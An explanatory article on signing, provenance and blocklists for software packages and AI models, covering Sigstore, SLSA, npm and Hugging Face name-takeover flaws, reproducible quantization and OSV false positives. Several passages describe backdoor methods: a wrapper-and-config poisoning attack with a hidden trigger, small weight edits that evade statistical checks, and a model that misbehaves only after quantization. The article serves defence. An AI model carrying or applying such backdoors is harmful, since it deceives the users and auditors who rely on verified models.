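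For Sigstore signatures, the OMS tool requires users to specify the expected signer. Its `verify` command takes both an identity, such as an email address, and a login provider. The provider matters because a different one might let a stranger register the same address without checking who owns it.

A badge on a web page is much weaker evidence than a signature users check themselves. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a design in which the model hub checks each signature and labels the model "signed". This helps if the page also shows who signed the model and the reader pays attention to the name. But an intruder who controls the hub could put the badge on any model. The design also lets users download the signature and check it on their own machines, which is safer.

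Some signatures come from the registry rather than the author. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's signature shows that the bytes match what somebody uploaded. This protects users from a tampered mirror, but not from a thief who uploads a release with a stolen token, because the registry signs that release too. A Linux distribution's signature usually means more, because distributions such as Debian build the packages themselves from source that vetted packagers supply.

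Even a rule that names the right signer can be too loose. On June 1, 2026, attackers published more than 30 malicious npm packages under a Red Hat name. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how they used a maintainer's hijacked account to publish from throwaway branches of the source repository, which the publishing rule allowed because it accepted any branch.

### Finding out who the right signer is

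Bob needs to learn which key is Alice's from a source that the attacker doesn't control, because an impostor can put any key in the signature file. Digests require such a source too, but with signatures Bob needs it only once for each signer rather than once for each release.

NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the web address of NGC, its catalogue of models and other software. NGC also supplies the models, so an intruder who controlled it could give a new user a false certificate along with a false model. Someone who had already saved the real certificate would notice. It therefore makes sense to download the certificate once, compare it with a colleague's copy if possible, and keep it with the project's other settings. Downloading it again for every check loses most of the benefit.

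Sigstore's checking software comes with Sigstore's own root of trust, so users don't need a certificate from each publisher. Nesbitt recounts that five keyholders signed this root in 2021. Users still have to learn which account a publisher signs with, usually from the publisher's website or documentation.

Sometimes that information isn't available anywhere. The user can then rely on *trust on first use*, which means accepting whoever signed the first release, recording that identity and refusing later releases from anyone else. SSH, a common tool for logging in to remote computers, similarly stores a server's key on the first connection and warns the user if the key later changes. The method gives no protection if the first release came from an impostor, so it works better for a library that a company has used for years without trouble than for a model that a new account uploaded yesterday.

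PyPI now makes a similar comparison for all its users. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) explains that the site warns when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version. A *workflow* is an automated job, such as one that builds and publishes a package. The site also warns when a project stops supplying attestations, the signed statements about how someone built or published a file.

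That second warning matters because an attacker who can't forge a signature can simply leave it out. In December 2024 attackers used a leaked token to upload malicious releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, and Nesbitt notes that those uploads had no attestations. False alarms also happen, for example when an organisation changes its name, so somebody has to find out why the signer changed.

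### Names that change hands

The expected signer is usually identified by a name, which someone else may later take over. The npm flaw mentioned earlier, which let strangers publish packages from reused repository names, was in *trusted publishing*. npm introduced this feature in July 2025 so that maintainers no longer had to store long-lived passwords or tokens. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish. That permission expires within minutes.

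According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, GitHub's token already contained the repository's permanent number, but npm didn't check it. A stranger who had claimed the old name needed only to add a workflow file with the right filename. Bloom Security's researchers successfully tested this on a package of their own. They counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, which together had over a million downloads a month.

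According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful publication from a repository. The attack therefore worked only if a maintainer had set up trusted publishing but never used it from that repository. GitHub also permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, though Bloom says it counted only names that a stranger could claim. It is unknown whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

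A malicious release published in this way would have carried a valid attestation. Help Net Security suggests checking that the attestation names the repository the project is supposed to come from. This check works for a user who knows the project has moved. But someone who had recorded the old repository name, perhaps through trust on first use, would have seen the name they expected and could have detected the new owner only by checking the permanent number.

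Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful publication ties it to the repository's permanent identity. This is still trust on first use, but an attacker has much less time to publish before the maintainer does. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab, another site for hosting code, has the same weakness.

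GitHub has also changed the tokens that its workflows use to identify themselves to other services. For repositories created or renamed after June 18, 2026, the token's main identity field includes permanent numbers, so octocat/my-repo becomes something like octocat-123456/my-repo-456789 (GitHub, 2026). Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners switch.

Model hubs have had the same problem. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the old path. Programs that loaded the original by name would receive the stranger's version. The researchers used this attack to run their own code on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that still offered models from deleted accounts.

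A signature could expose this kind of swap, because the new owner of the account name wouldn't have the old owner's private key. The signature might not expose it if the expected signer were the hub account itself, as in the design that OpenSSF describes. The hub would then have to retire old names permanently or include a permanent number in each certificate. Email addresses carry a similar risk, since a company may give a former employee's address to someone else, and whoever buys an expired domain can receive its mail.

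### Signing only some of the files

A signature from the right person protects only the files it covers. In a typical safetensors repository the chat template is separate from the weights, so a signature on the weights alone leaves an attacker free to change the template. (A GGUF file usually includes the template, so a signature on the whole file covers both.)

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that exploits this kind of gap. They left the models unchanged and altered the wrapper, which is code that prepares prompts and formats answers, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The new behaviour switched on when values in the configuration file met a hidden condition in the wrapper, which made the change harder to spot by inspecting either file alone. The researchers used harmless changes, such as adding a banner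 to an answer or altering a disclaimer.

The hidden switch worked as designed on all 15 language and vision models. On five of seven benchmarks, scores changed by less than one percentage point, so routine ability tests would probably not have revealed the tampering.

Arif and colleagues also tried the attack when signatures covered the weights, containers or packages but not the wrapper and configuration file. In their five main test models, the altered behaviour still got through 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% without any defence. In principle, partial signing shouldn't reduce the rate at all, because checking the signature on the weights leaves the wrapper unchanged. The researchers attribute variation in these rates to how programs formatted, parsed or filtered the answers, so the drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps against this attack.

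If the original publisher signs the wrapper and configuration file too, any change to them makes verification fail. But an attacker can still sign the altered bundle under another name, so the user has to check that the signature is the original publisher's.

One OMS signature can cover the template, configuration and Python files in a model's folder. The model's publisher has never seen a wrapper in the user's own application, so the publisher's signature can't cover it. The team that builds the application has to sign the wrapper's files itself or pin their digests.

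### Who signs models now

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer such signatures. One of the signed models it shows is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released the copy, not that Meta did, so the user relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

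It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists, has integrated OMS. OpenSSF lists it among the hubs that have, but then describes the work as an experiment with a prototype. In the prototype, the hub signs each model automatically during upload, with the uploader's account as the identity. Authors don't have to learn a new tool, which probably matters a great deal for adoption, but someone who steals an author's password can get signatures just as easily.

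Hugging Face is the largest of the three hubs, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have integrated OMS. Sigstore's announcement of the signing tool mentioned Hugging Face only as a place where developers could integrate the tool. Hugging Face has long let authors sign their changes with GPG, an older signing system, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) put the rate of good signatures on the hub below 2%. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* still described cryptographic evidence of a model's origin as limited in many repositories.

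A publisher can use OMS on Hugging Face without special support from the site, because a detached signature is one more file to upload. IBM began supplying signature files with its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025. The usual command for loading a model doesn't check the signatures, so the user has to download the signature file, find out which identity IBM signs with and run the verification tool before loading the model.

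## Provenance: how an artifact was made

A valid signature on one of IBM's Granite models shows that IBM released the files. It doesn't show what data IBM trained the model on, which code it used, or whether somebody changed the weights before IBM signed them. A publisher can record these details, the model's provenance, in a signed attestation that identifies the model by its digest.

### Three kinds of claim

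CoSAI recommends the *claimant model*, in which the maker of an artifact signs one or more claims about it. It divides these into integrity claims, provenance claims and claims about other properties. Suppose that a company called Northfield releases a chat model called Heron. It might sign one claim of each type:

| Type of claim | Example | How a user could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Heron has the root digest 5e1c… | Hash the files |
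| Provenance | Northfield made Heron by fine-tuning base model 90ab… on dataset 77d2… with script c41f… | Repeat the fine-tuning, if Northfield shares everything needed |
| Other property | Heron answers 81% of the questions in a certain medical test correctly | Run the test |

The signature shows that Northfield made the claim, but not that the claim is true. Northfield could knowingly sign a false test score, or it could sign a false claim by mistake, for instance because an engineer recorded the wrong dataset.

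A user therefore has to decide whether to trust Northfield before relying on what it signed. CoSAI suggests that users trust a signer less after one of its claims turns out to be false. This gives an established company a reason to be careful, but only if someone is likely to discover the falsehood. An attacker with a new account has no reputation to lose. Claims from other organisations can help. For example, an independent laboratory could run the medical test and sign its own result as a separate attestation.

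### What a build attestation contains

For software packages, the build server can record the provenance, so users don't have to rely on the author's account. OpenSSF publishes guidelines called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), which include a standard format for these records. Like an OMS signature, a SLSA attestation is an in-toto statement. It has these main fields:

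| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Names and digests of the finished files | hello-1.0.tar.gz, 3b7e… |
| buildType | The kind of build, which determines how to read the other fields | A GitHub Actions workflow |
| externalParameters | Settings that whoever started the build could choose | Repository octocat/hello-world, branch main |
| internalParameters | Settings that the build platform chose | Type of machine |
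| resolvedDependencies | Files that the build fetched, with their digests | Commit 7fd1a60b… of the repository |
| builder.id | The build platform | GitHub's own build machines |
| metadata | An identifier for this build, with its start and finish times | Build 4182, 10:02 to 10:09 |
| byproducts | Other files that could help an investigation | The build log |

A user first checks that the signer is allowed to sign for that platform. GitHub's signature is acceptable for a build on GitHub Actions, for example, but not for one on Google Cloud Build. The user then compares the subject's digest with that of the downloaded file, and the external parameters with the expected values.

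SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* illustrates the last check with a package that should come from the repository good/my-package. An attacker builds it from evilfork/my-package on the usual platform. The attestation is genuine and correctly names evilfork/my-package as the source, so a user who compares it with the expected repository will reject the package. In a subtler attack, the attacker builds from the right repository but adds a compiler setting that changes what the program does. A user should therefore also reject external parameters they don't recognise.

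The internal parameters need no such check, because the user already trusts the platform that set them. The list of dependencies may be incomplete, so the build may have used files that aren't on it.

As with the expected signer, the user has to learn the right repository, branch and workflow from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

### How hard the provenance is to forge

SLSA's Build levels describe how well a platform protects its builds and the records it makes of them. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. The provenance may be unsigned, so anyone can forge it, but it can still reveal mistakes, such as building a release from the wrong commit.

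At Level 2, the author must build the package on a hosted platform rather than a personal computer, and the platform must generate and sign the provenance. This stops tampering after the build. If a thief with a stolen registry password downloads the finished package, adds malware and uploads it again, the new file won't match the signed provenance. npm's built-in provenance reaches this level.

However, the author still controls the steps that run during the build, and level 2 doesn't require the platform to isolate those steps from its signing credentials or from other builds. SLSA therefore describes level 2 as requiring trust in each developer. For example, a malicious build might put an altered file in a shared cache, and a later legitimate build would then include that file in a release. Attackers exploited this gap in May 2026, when they published malicious TanStack packages with valid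 attestations.

Level 3 stops this kind of tampering by isolating builds. Each build runs in a fresh environment, can't alter other builds through a shared cache, and can't reach the signing key. The platform must also generate or verify everything in the provenance except the names and digests of the output files. A malicious build could therefore list somebody else's package as its output, but this would achieve nothing because the provenance would still name the malicious repository.

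At level 3 the user trusts the platform instead of every developer who uses it. Projects on GitHub currently reach level 3 by running a shared workflow, so their users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Intruders who take over the platform, as happened at SolarWinds, could still issue false provenance.

The levels also don't measure the author's honesty, since anyone can build malware on a level 3 platform. Each level applies to a single build, so a level 3 package may depend on packages with no provenance.

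### Where the source code came from

A secure build is of little use if somebody has slipped malicious code into the source. In November 2025 SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of its specification, which added a Source Track for this problem. SLSA's *Source* requirements concern the project and the service that hosts its code, such as GitHub:

| Source level | Requirement | Whom the user trusts | What it stops |
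|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system | Everyone who can change the code | No deliberate attack, though users can refer to an exact revision |
| 2 | The service preserves the history and issues a tamper-resistant record of each change | The service to keep accurate records, and everyone who can change the code | Rewriting the history to hide a malicious change |
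| 3 | The service continuously enforces the project's rules on protected branches | The service, and the project to choose good rules | Getting around a rule, for instance by skipping a required test |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | The service, and at least one of the two people | A malicious change by one insider or through one stolen account |

If a project switches a level 3 rule off for a week, it can claim continuous enforcement only from the first change after the rule is back on. This prevents someone from disabling a rule, adding malicious code and restoring the rule unnoticed.

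In SLSA's example for level 4, a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added code that redirected funds to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught this. But reviewers sometimes miss things, and a project may exempt automated tools from review. All four levels also depend on the security of the hosting service. Attackers once broke into the server that hosted the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes.

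Source attestations are most useful together with build attestations. The source attestation can show that two people approved a revision, and the build attestation can show that the package came from that revision. SLSA is also drafting a track that would use hardware to detect tampering with the machines that run builds.

### Why models are harder to trace

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar attestation for a training run. The attestation would identify the datasets and how the run sampled them, the training code, the software environment, the main training settings and the processor type. It would also give the start and finish times and digests of the logs and of the finished model.

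Such a claim is hard to check. A stranger can often rebuild a software package in minutes, but repeating the training of a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and the new weights would probably differ from the originals. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs split long sums among many processing units and may add the parts in a different order each time, and the tiny differences that result can grow over a long training run.

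The record of the data is usually incomplete too. A dataset's digest identifies the files a run used, but it doesn't show where their contents came from or whether somebody poisoned them. The publisher may not know who wrote each of the millions of web pages in a dataset, and may not be allowed to share private data with anyone who wants to check it. Spoczynski and Melara add that current methods can't efficiently tie attestations about training data to the models trained on it.

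Other people also keep changing a model after its release. One may fine-tune Heron, which means training it further on specialised data. Another may convert the result to a different file format, and a third may compress it. Each step changes the bytes, so Northfield's signature no longer matches. CoSAI asks everyone who alters a model to sign the new version and pass on the claims they checked, which creates a chain back to the original. But according to Spoczynski and Melara, some models involve dozens of contributors, and the chain has a gap if even one of them publishes without an attestation.

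Researchers can sometimes fill such a gap by comparing the models' weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test of whether one model derives from another. The test requires access to both models and could expose someone who falsely presents a model as a version of Heron. It can't rule out that the maker of a genuine derivative added a backdoor.

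### Can anyone check a quantized model?

Compression should be the easiest of these steps to check, because it takes little computing power compared with training. People who run models on their own computers usually download a *quantized* copy, which is compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits. The copy is often a GGUF file from someone other than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same file.

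Researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weight file. For each of the remaining 198, they chose one representative file and looked for the full-precision weights, the version of the quantization program, any calibration data, and the environment in which the program was compiled.

None of the 198 repositories recorded all four. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them (74.7%), but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting, partly because the GGUF format has no standard field for such details. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the repositories' descriptions. They found that 19 named the release of llama.cpp, the program that most of these publishers use, but none fully described how it was compiled.

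The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all by a publisher called bartowski who discloses more than most. The files were a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using only the information in the descriptions, Liu and Tsai reproduced one of the eight, an 8-bit file. They then supplied two settings that the descriptions left out:

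| Processor type | Files that matched after adding both settings |
|---|---|
| x86 (most PCs and servers) | 7 of 8 |
| arm64 (recent Macs and most phones) | 5 of 8 |

A match here means all the weights were identical bit for bit. The comparison left out the file's metadata, where llama.cpp records details such as a file's location on the publisher's computer.

One missing setting was the recipe, which specifies how many bits to use for each part of the model. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit recipe, but the publisher had kept some parts of the newer models at higher precision. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 available quantized versions of the smallest model. They reproduced none from the label alone, but all 23 with the right recipe.

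The other setting controls how the program rounds. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both in one operation and round once. Suppose it keeps two digits of each result and computes 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02. In two operations, it rounds 1.44 to 1.4, adds 0.02 and rounds the sum, 1.42, to 1.4. In one operation, it rounds 1.46 to 1.5.

Such differences can change the file because of how quantization works. llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks and stores a small whole number for each weight and a scale for each block. With a scale of 0.02, the number 7 stands for a weight of about 0.14. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and a tiny rounding difference can make it choose a different scale.

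Liu and Tsai tested this by quantizing the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC. With default settings, the results differed between the machines for three of the four formats they tried. All four matched once they compiled the program with the single-operation method turned off. The change had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

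On x86, the default build already used the right rounding. Each published file also stores the recipe in its header, so a checker could copy it and try likely build settings until one matched. Liu and Tsai found that this would work for at least three of the 198 representative files. The result of zero therefore shows how little publishers record, not that none of the files can be reproduced.

The one file that never matched on x86 was the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, which the publisher had made with an older release of llama.cpp. By default, that release is compiled for the processor of the machine it is built on. In the best of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried, 170 of the model's 339 weight arrays matched. On arm64, two 8-bit files also failed to match, each because of one array in which blocks of zeros had different bytes but the same values.

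Many publishers run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter most. They store the results in an *importance matrix*, which guides the search for scales. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. A publisher who wants others to check a file therefore has to supply the original matrix.

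The trial covered only a few models from one publisher, and quantization methods that run on GPUs may be harder to reproduce. Still, publishers could remove most of the obstacles found in the trial with little effort.

### Why the quantizer's signature isn't enough

Suppose Northfield signs Heron's original weights, and a volunteer quantizes them and signs the result. A user can check both signatures, but the files have different digests, and neither signature shows that the quantized file came from the original. If the volunteer had added a backdoor during quantization, both signatures would still be valid.

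The volunteer could also link the two files by signing a provenance claim that gives the digest of Northfield's weights as the input, but a dishonest volunteer could sign the same claim. To check whether the claim is true, somebody has to quantize Northfield's weights again and compare digests.

Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of everything that went into the quantized file: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the build environment, and other components such as the chat template. SLSA's format has fields that could hold all this, but none of the standards they examined requires the importance matrix or enough detail to recreate the build environment.

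Liu and Tsai found that it isn't enough for the two files to be nearly the same. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, someone could make about two million small, scattered changes without exceeding the differences that honest builds can produce. Far fewer changes can do damage if an attacker chooses them well. The researchers slightly altered the weights for a single word and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical tests did not detect the change. The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

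Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has changed m of a file's N blocks and a user checks k blocks at random, the chance of missing every change is at most

e^(−km/N)

A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker changed 100 of them, the user would have to check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding a changed one. Repeating the whole quantization and requiring an exact match is simpler.

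### Independent rebuilding

Most users won't repeat a build themselves, but they can rely on *rebuilders*, people or organisations that do so and publish the results. Software developers have worked for years on making builds reproducible. More than 96% of packages in one Debian release came out identical when the project built them twice under deliberately different conditions.

Rebuilding an artifact tests the builder's claims about how it was made without having to trust the builder. If the stated inputs and process always produce the same file, a mismatch shows that the published file was made some other way. One honest rebuilder is enough to detect this. Liu and Tsai propose that rebuilders of quantized models put their signed results in a transparency log. Users can also download packages directly from a rebuilder, which protects them if an attacker has compromised the original build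 platform.

The rebuilders have to be independent of one another. SLSA warns that if they all run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it could compromise them all at once. Companies with secret source code or weights may also be unwilling to give outsiders the materials needed for a rebuild.

If nobody can reproduce a file exactly, a processor with special security hardware could sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the hardware and whoever approved the program.

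Neither method protects against malicious inputs. If a package's source code contains malware, an honest rebuilder will produce the same malware and report a match. The same is true of a backdoor in a model's original weights. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper that Liu and Tsai cite, describes an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. The quantizer works as intended, so every rebuild matches, and someone who tests only the original model may find nothing suspicious.

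## Blocklists: who decides what is on them, and how they err

To catch malware that a rebuild reproduces, someone has to examine what the artifact does. A blocklist contains the published results of these examinations, so thousands of teams don't each have to analyze the same package.

Software checks an artifact against a blocklist by looking up a *key*, such as the artifact's digest or a package's name and version. If it finds no match, it follows the *default*, which for a blocklist is to let the artifact through. An artifact that is not on the list is therefore not known to be bad, but it may be malware that nobody has examined yet.

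### What a list can match

The choice of key affects which malware gets through and which harmless artifacts get stopped:

| Key | What it misses | What it blocks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Any copy that differs by even one byte | Almost nothing, unless the entry itself is a mistake |
| Name and version | The same malware under another name or version number | A different package that shares the name and version |
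| Name and version range | Malicious versions outside the range | Clean versions inside the range |
| Publisher | The same attacker with a new account | Harmless releases from an honest publisher whose account an attacker hijacked |

Public lists of malicious packages mostly identify them by name and version, as package managers do. A scanner that only matches these details doesn't check a package's contents, so it flags a harmless package if its name and version are listed. Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, used this to test a scanner safely. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a public database of software flaws and malware, lists every version of Reuests, a malicious package named after the popular Requests library. Douglas created a harmless dummy package with the same name.

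The same article contains an accidental example of a wrong key. Attackers had compromised versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 of axios, a popular JavaScript library, but the sample query uses 1.4.1 instead of 1.14.1. That query would not return the malware record, so a user would think the package was safe.

Blocklists that match packages by name can also flag harmless ones. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, a user asked how to stop Amazon's scanner from flagging a package that had the same name as a malicious one. This can easily happen to a company that names its private packages without checking the public registry.

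A blocklist entry that covers a range of versions can wrongly flag clean releases published after an attack. In September 2025, attackers released malicious versions 4.1.1 and 4.1.2 of tinycolor, an npm package. Classmethod's *I tested extended scanning of container images containing tinycolor* (2025) describes a test of Amazon's scanner a few days later. The scanner passed version 4.1.0, from before the attack, but flagged the clean 4.2.0 as critical malware. The tester suspected that the database entry did not yet reflect the fix. A range that started at 4.1.1 and had no end would produce this result.

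Blocking a publisher is the bluntest method. It would have stopped the malicious npm packages that attackers released under a Red Hat name in June 2026, but it would also have blocked all the legitimate packages under that name. Blocking a file's digest is the most precise method, and it still works if someone uploads the same malicious file under a new name.

### Allowlists reverse the default

An *allowlist* names the artifacts or actions that a user accepts, and the software rejects everything else. Pins and rules about the expected signer both work this way. An allowlist can stop new malware before anyone discovers it, but also stops harmless things that nobody has added yet.

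The loader from *PickleBall* analyses a library's source code to work out which functions a type of model needs, and permits only those. It failed on about 20% of harmless models, but it blocked all the malicious models in its evaluation, as Ali and Case (2026) note in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*.

Most scanners for model files look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Ali and Case point out that the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on its arguments, so adding functions to the list doesn't solve the problem. A longer list catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models.

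A bank that runs three models can reasonably keep an allowlist by hand. A researcher who tries 50 new models a week would spend much of the week approving them, and would probably soon start approving them without checking.

### One record, field by field

OSV's *Malicious code in openai-agents-helpers (npm)* (2026) is a typical entry for a malicious package. The package's name and description suggested a connection with OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents, but OpenAI had nothing to do with it. These are the main fields:

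| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| id | MAL-2026-6582 | Identifies the record; MAL marks malware rather than an accidental flaw |
| aliases | GHSA-3mxc-g5f6-qr8c | Points to GitHub's entry for the same package |
| published, modified | June 29 and July 9, 2026 | Give the date of the first report and of the latest change |
| details | One text from Amazon and one from GitHub | Describe the malware |
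| package | openai-agents-helpers on npm | Gives the name and registry to match |
| ranges | Introduced at version 0, with no end | Covers every version, including future ones |
| versions | 25 versions, from 0.1.0 to 1.3.3 | Lists the versions that finders reported |
| origins | 25 reports from Amazon and one from GitHub | Shows who reported which versions, and when |
| indicators | Digests of two files inside the package and of release 1.3.2 | Help investigators recognise the malware |
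| credits | Amazon Inspector | Names the finder |

The record gives package digests for only one of the 25 versions, so a tool that matched packages by digest would recognise 1.3.2 and miss the rest. Tools that read version ranges could still block the older versions from the start, because Amazon's first report named version 1.3.2 but also included a range beginning at 0. A tool that read only the list of versions would have missed most of them until July 9.

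The details field gives Amazon's reasons for considering the package malicious. On installation, a script collected the user's login names, the email addresses attached to their SSH keys, the names of their cloud accounts and similar data, and sent everything to a fixed web address. The script skipped lines that contained credentials, and users could turn the collection off. Some legitimate programs also collect usage data unless the user objects, so Amazon had to judge whether this collection was malicious. It cited the imitation of OpenAI's branding, the undocumented destination and the value of the data to someone planning a targeted phishing attack.

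GitHub's text is a general warning that any computer with the package may be under someone else's control. It contains no details about this package, so it doesn't show whether GitHub examined the code independently.

The record has no field for how certain the finding was. A tool that reads only the name and version gives the same result whether an analyst confirmed the malware by examining its code line by line or an automated scanner flagged it as possible malware.

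### From finders to users' tools

Registries have often removed malicious packages without a public record, so anyone who wanted a full list had to compile it from many sources. Brown and Kadouri give this as a reason for the malicious-packages repository, which OpenSSF launched in 2023 with over 15,000 reports. The first reports came from GitHub, the security firm Checkmarx and OpenSSF's Package Analysis project. That project installs and runs new packages, records their commands and network traffic, and uses rules to decide which ones are malicious.

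According to OpenSSF's *How to contribute*, anyone can propose a report as a change to the repository, and the project reviews it. An organisation with a large collection of reports can submit them in bulk. An organisation that continually finds malware can have OpenSSF's software collect its reports automatically, provided few of them are false alarms. The software combines all reports about a package into one record, keeping one description from each source and dropping any severity ratings.

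OSV then publishes the records, and users' tools look them up. OSV-Scanner, for example, compares a project's lockfile with the database. Douglas says that a GitHub version of the scanner can reject a proposed code change that would add a listed package.

GitHub also copies the records into its Advisory Database. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that importing them extended its malware advisories from npm to eight kinds of packages, including Python's. The importer rejects records in the wrong format, converts the rest and publishes them without human review. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for monitoring dependencies, then warns the owners of affected projects if they have turned on malware alerts.

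Some of the data returns to its source, because GitHub also sends its own npm reports to OpenSSF. Each report is labelled with its origin, so the importer can skip those that originated at GitHub. In a test on live data, reports from GitHub made up more than half of the new npm reports each month.

Most of the entries in OpenSSF's repository seem to come from Amazon. Amazon Inspector, a service that scans the software of Amazon's cloud customers, had identified 188,550 malicious packages by May 13, 2026, all but 12 of them on npm, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research*. At about that time, Vulners, a search engine for security records, showed 225,867 entries from OpenSSF's repository.

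More than 150,000 of the packages Amazon submitted to OpenSSF came from a single campaign. AWS linked them to tea.xyz, a blockchain system for rewarding open-source developers, and says each received an OpenSSF identifier within 30 minutes of submission. The campaign apparently aimed to collect rewards by flooding npm with packages, which presumably few developers would ever have installed. The size of the list is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects people.

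### Harmless packages on the list

On May 26, 2026, OSV withdrew 157 reports of malicious packages because they were false alarms. In *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*, an article for the security firm Socket, Gooding traces the false alarms to automated reports from Amazon Inspector.

One of the accused packages was FastAPI, a widely used Python framework for web services. OSV's *Malicious code in fastapi (PyPI)* (2026) records the reasons. Version 0.136.3 had added a package called fastar to its optional dependencies, and the README did not mention it. Amazon's report said that the name fastar looked like an imitation of FastAPI's, and that whoever controlled fastar could run code on a very large number of machines, "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains". The second point is true of any dependency of a popular package, and the report identified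 no harmful code in either FastAPI or fastar.

Other reports relied on equally weak evidence. OSV's *Malicious code in strawberry-graphql (PyPI)* (2026) shows that Amazon mistook the real Strawberry GraphQL library for an impostor because it depended on a package called cross-web instead of python-multipart. Another withdrawn report (OSV, 2026) itself states that the package had no installation scripts, network code or access to credentials, but Amazon objected that it would pull in other packages from the same group.

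OpenSSF's software imported the FastAPI report at 05:52 UTC on May 26, and the report was withdrawn at 13:04, just over seven hours later. The last of these three reports remained in place for almost 16 hours. In the meantime, according to Socket, the errors reached security scanners, automated build systems and the software that enforces companies' security policies. Builds failed, companies started emergency reviews, and maintainers had to prove that nobody had tampered with their packages.

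Amazon and OpenSSF had both supposedly checked the reports. Amazon says its research combines automated detection with review by expert analysts. In an earlier article, *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm*, AWS also wrote that OpenSSF's maintainers "rigorously" reviewed its reports before accepting them. Socket says the reports went from Amazon into the database without human validation. A reviewer who had opened fastar and looked for malicious code could have questioned the FastAPI report within minutes.

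Amazon's limited experience with PyPI may have contributed. It made all 12 of its finds there up to May 13 in that same week, so its software had probably been used little on Python packages when it flagged FastAPI ten days later.

GitHub's importer has some protection against bad data from OpenSSF. If one run would create more advisories than a set limit, the importer stops and publishes none of them. Each advisory records which revision of OpenSSF's repository it came from, and GitHub can undo a whole batch at once. These measures would help against a flood of false reports, but a single false report about FastAPI in the correct format would pass. GitHub would probably first learn of the error through complaints from users.

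A withdrawn record also stays in the database. OSV adds the time of withdrawal but keeps the original title and accusations, so a tool that doesn't check the new field will still treat FastAPI 0.136.3 as malware. Other databases have their own copies, each of which needs to be corrected separately. Corgea's *Malicious code in strawberry-graphql (PyPI)*, for instance, presents the Strawberry report under the heading "CRITICAL PyPI Malware".

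### How much evidence an entry needs

OSV's *Malicious code in fastapii (PyPI)* concerns an impostor of FastAPI whose name has one extra letter. Amazon's report describes an installation step that decodes hidden code, which downloads a program and starts it in the background. Anyone with a copy of the package can check these claims, whereas the false report on the real FastAPI contained only a prediction of what somebody might do later.

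Some organisations ask for this stronger kind of evidence. OpenSourceMalware, another public list, tells contributors to confirm malicious intent before reporting anything, and suggests they should be able to explain what the code does and why it is harmful. It shows each contributor's false alarms on their profile. npm confirms that a report is valid before it removes a package.

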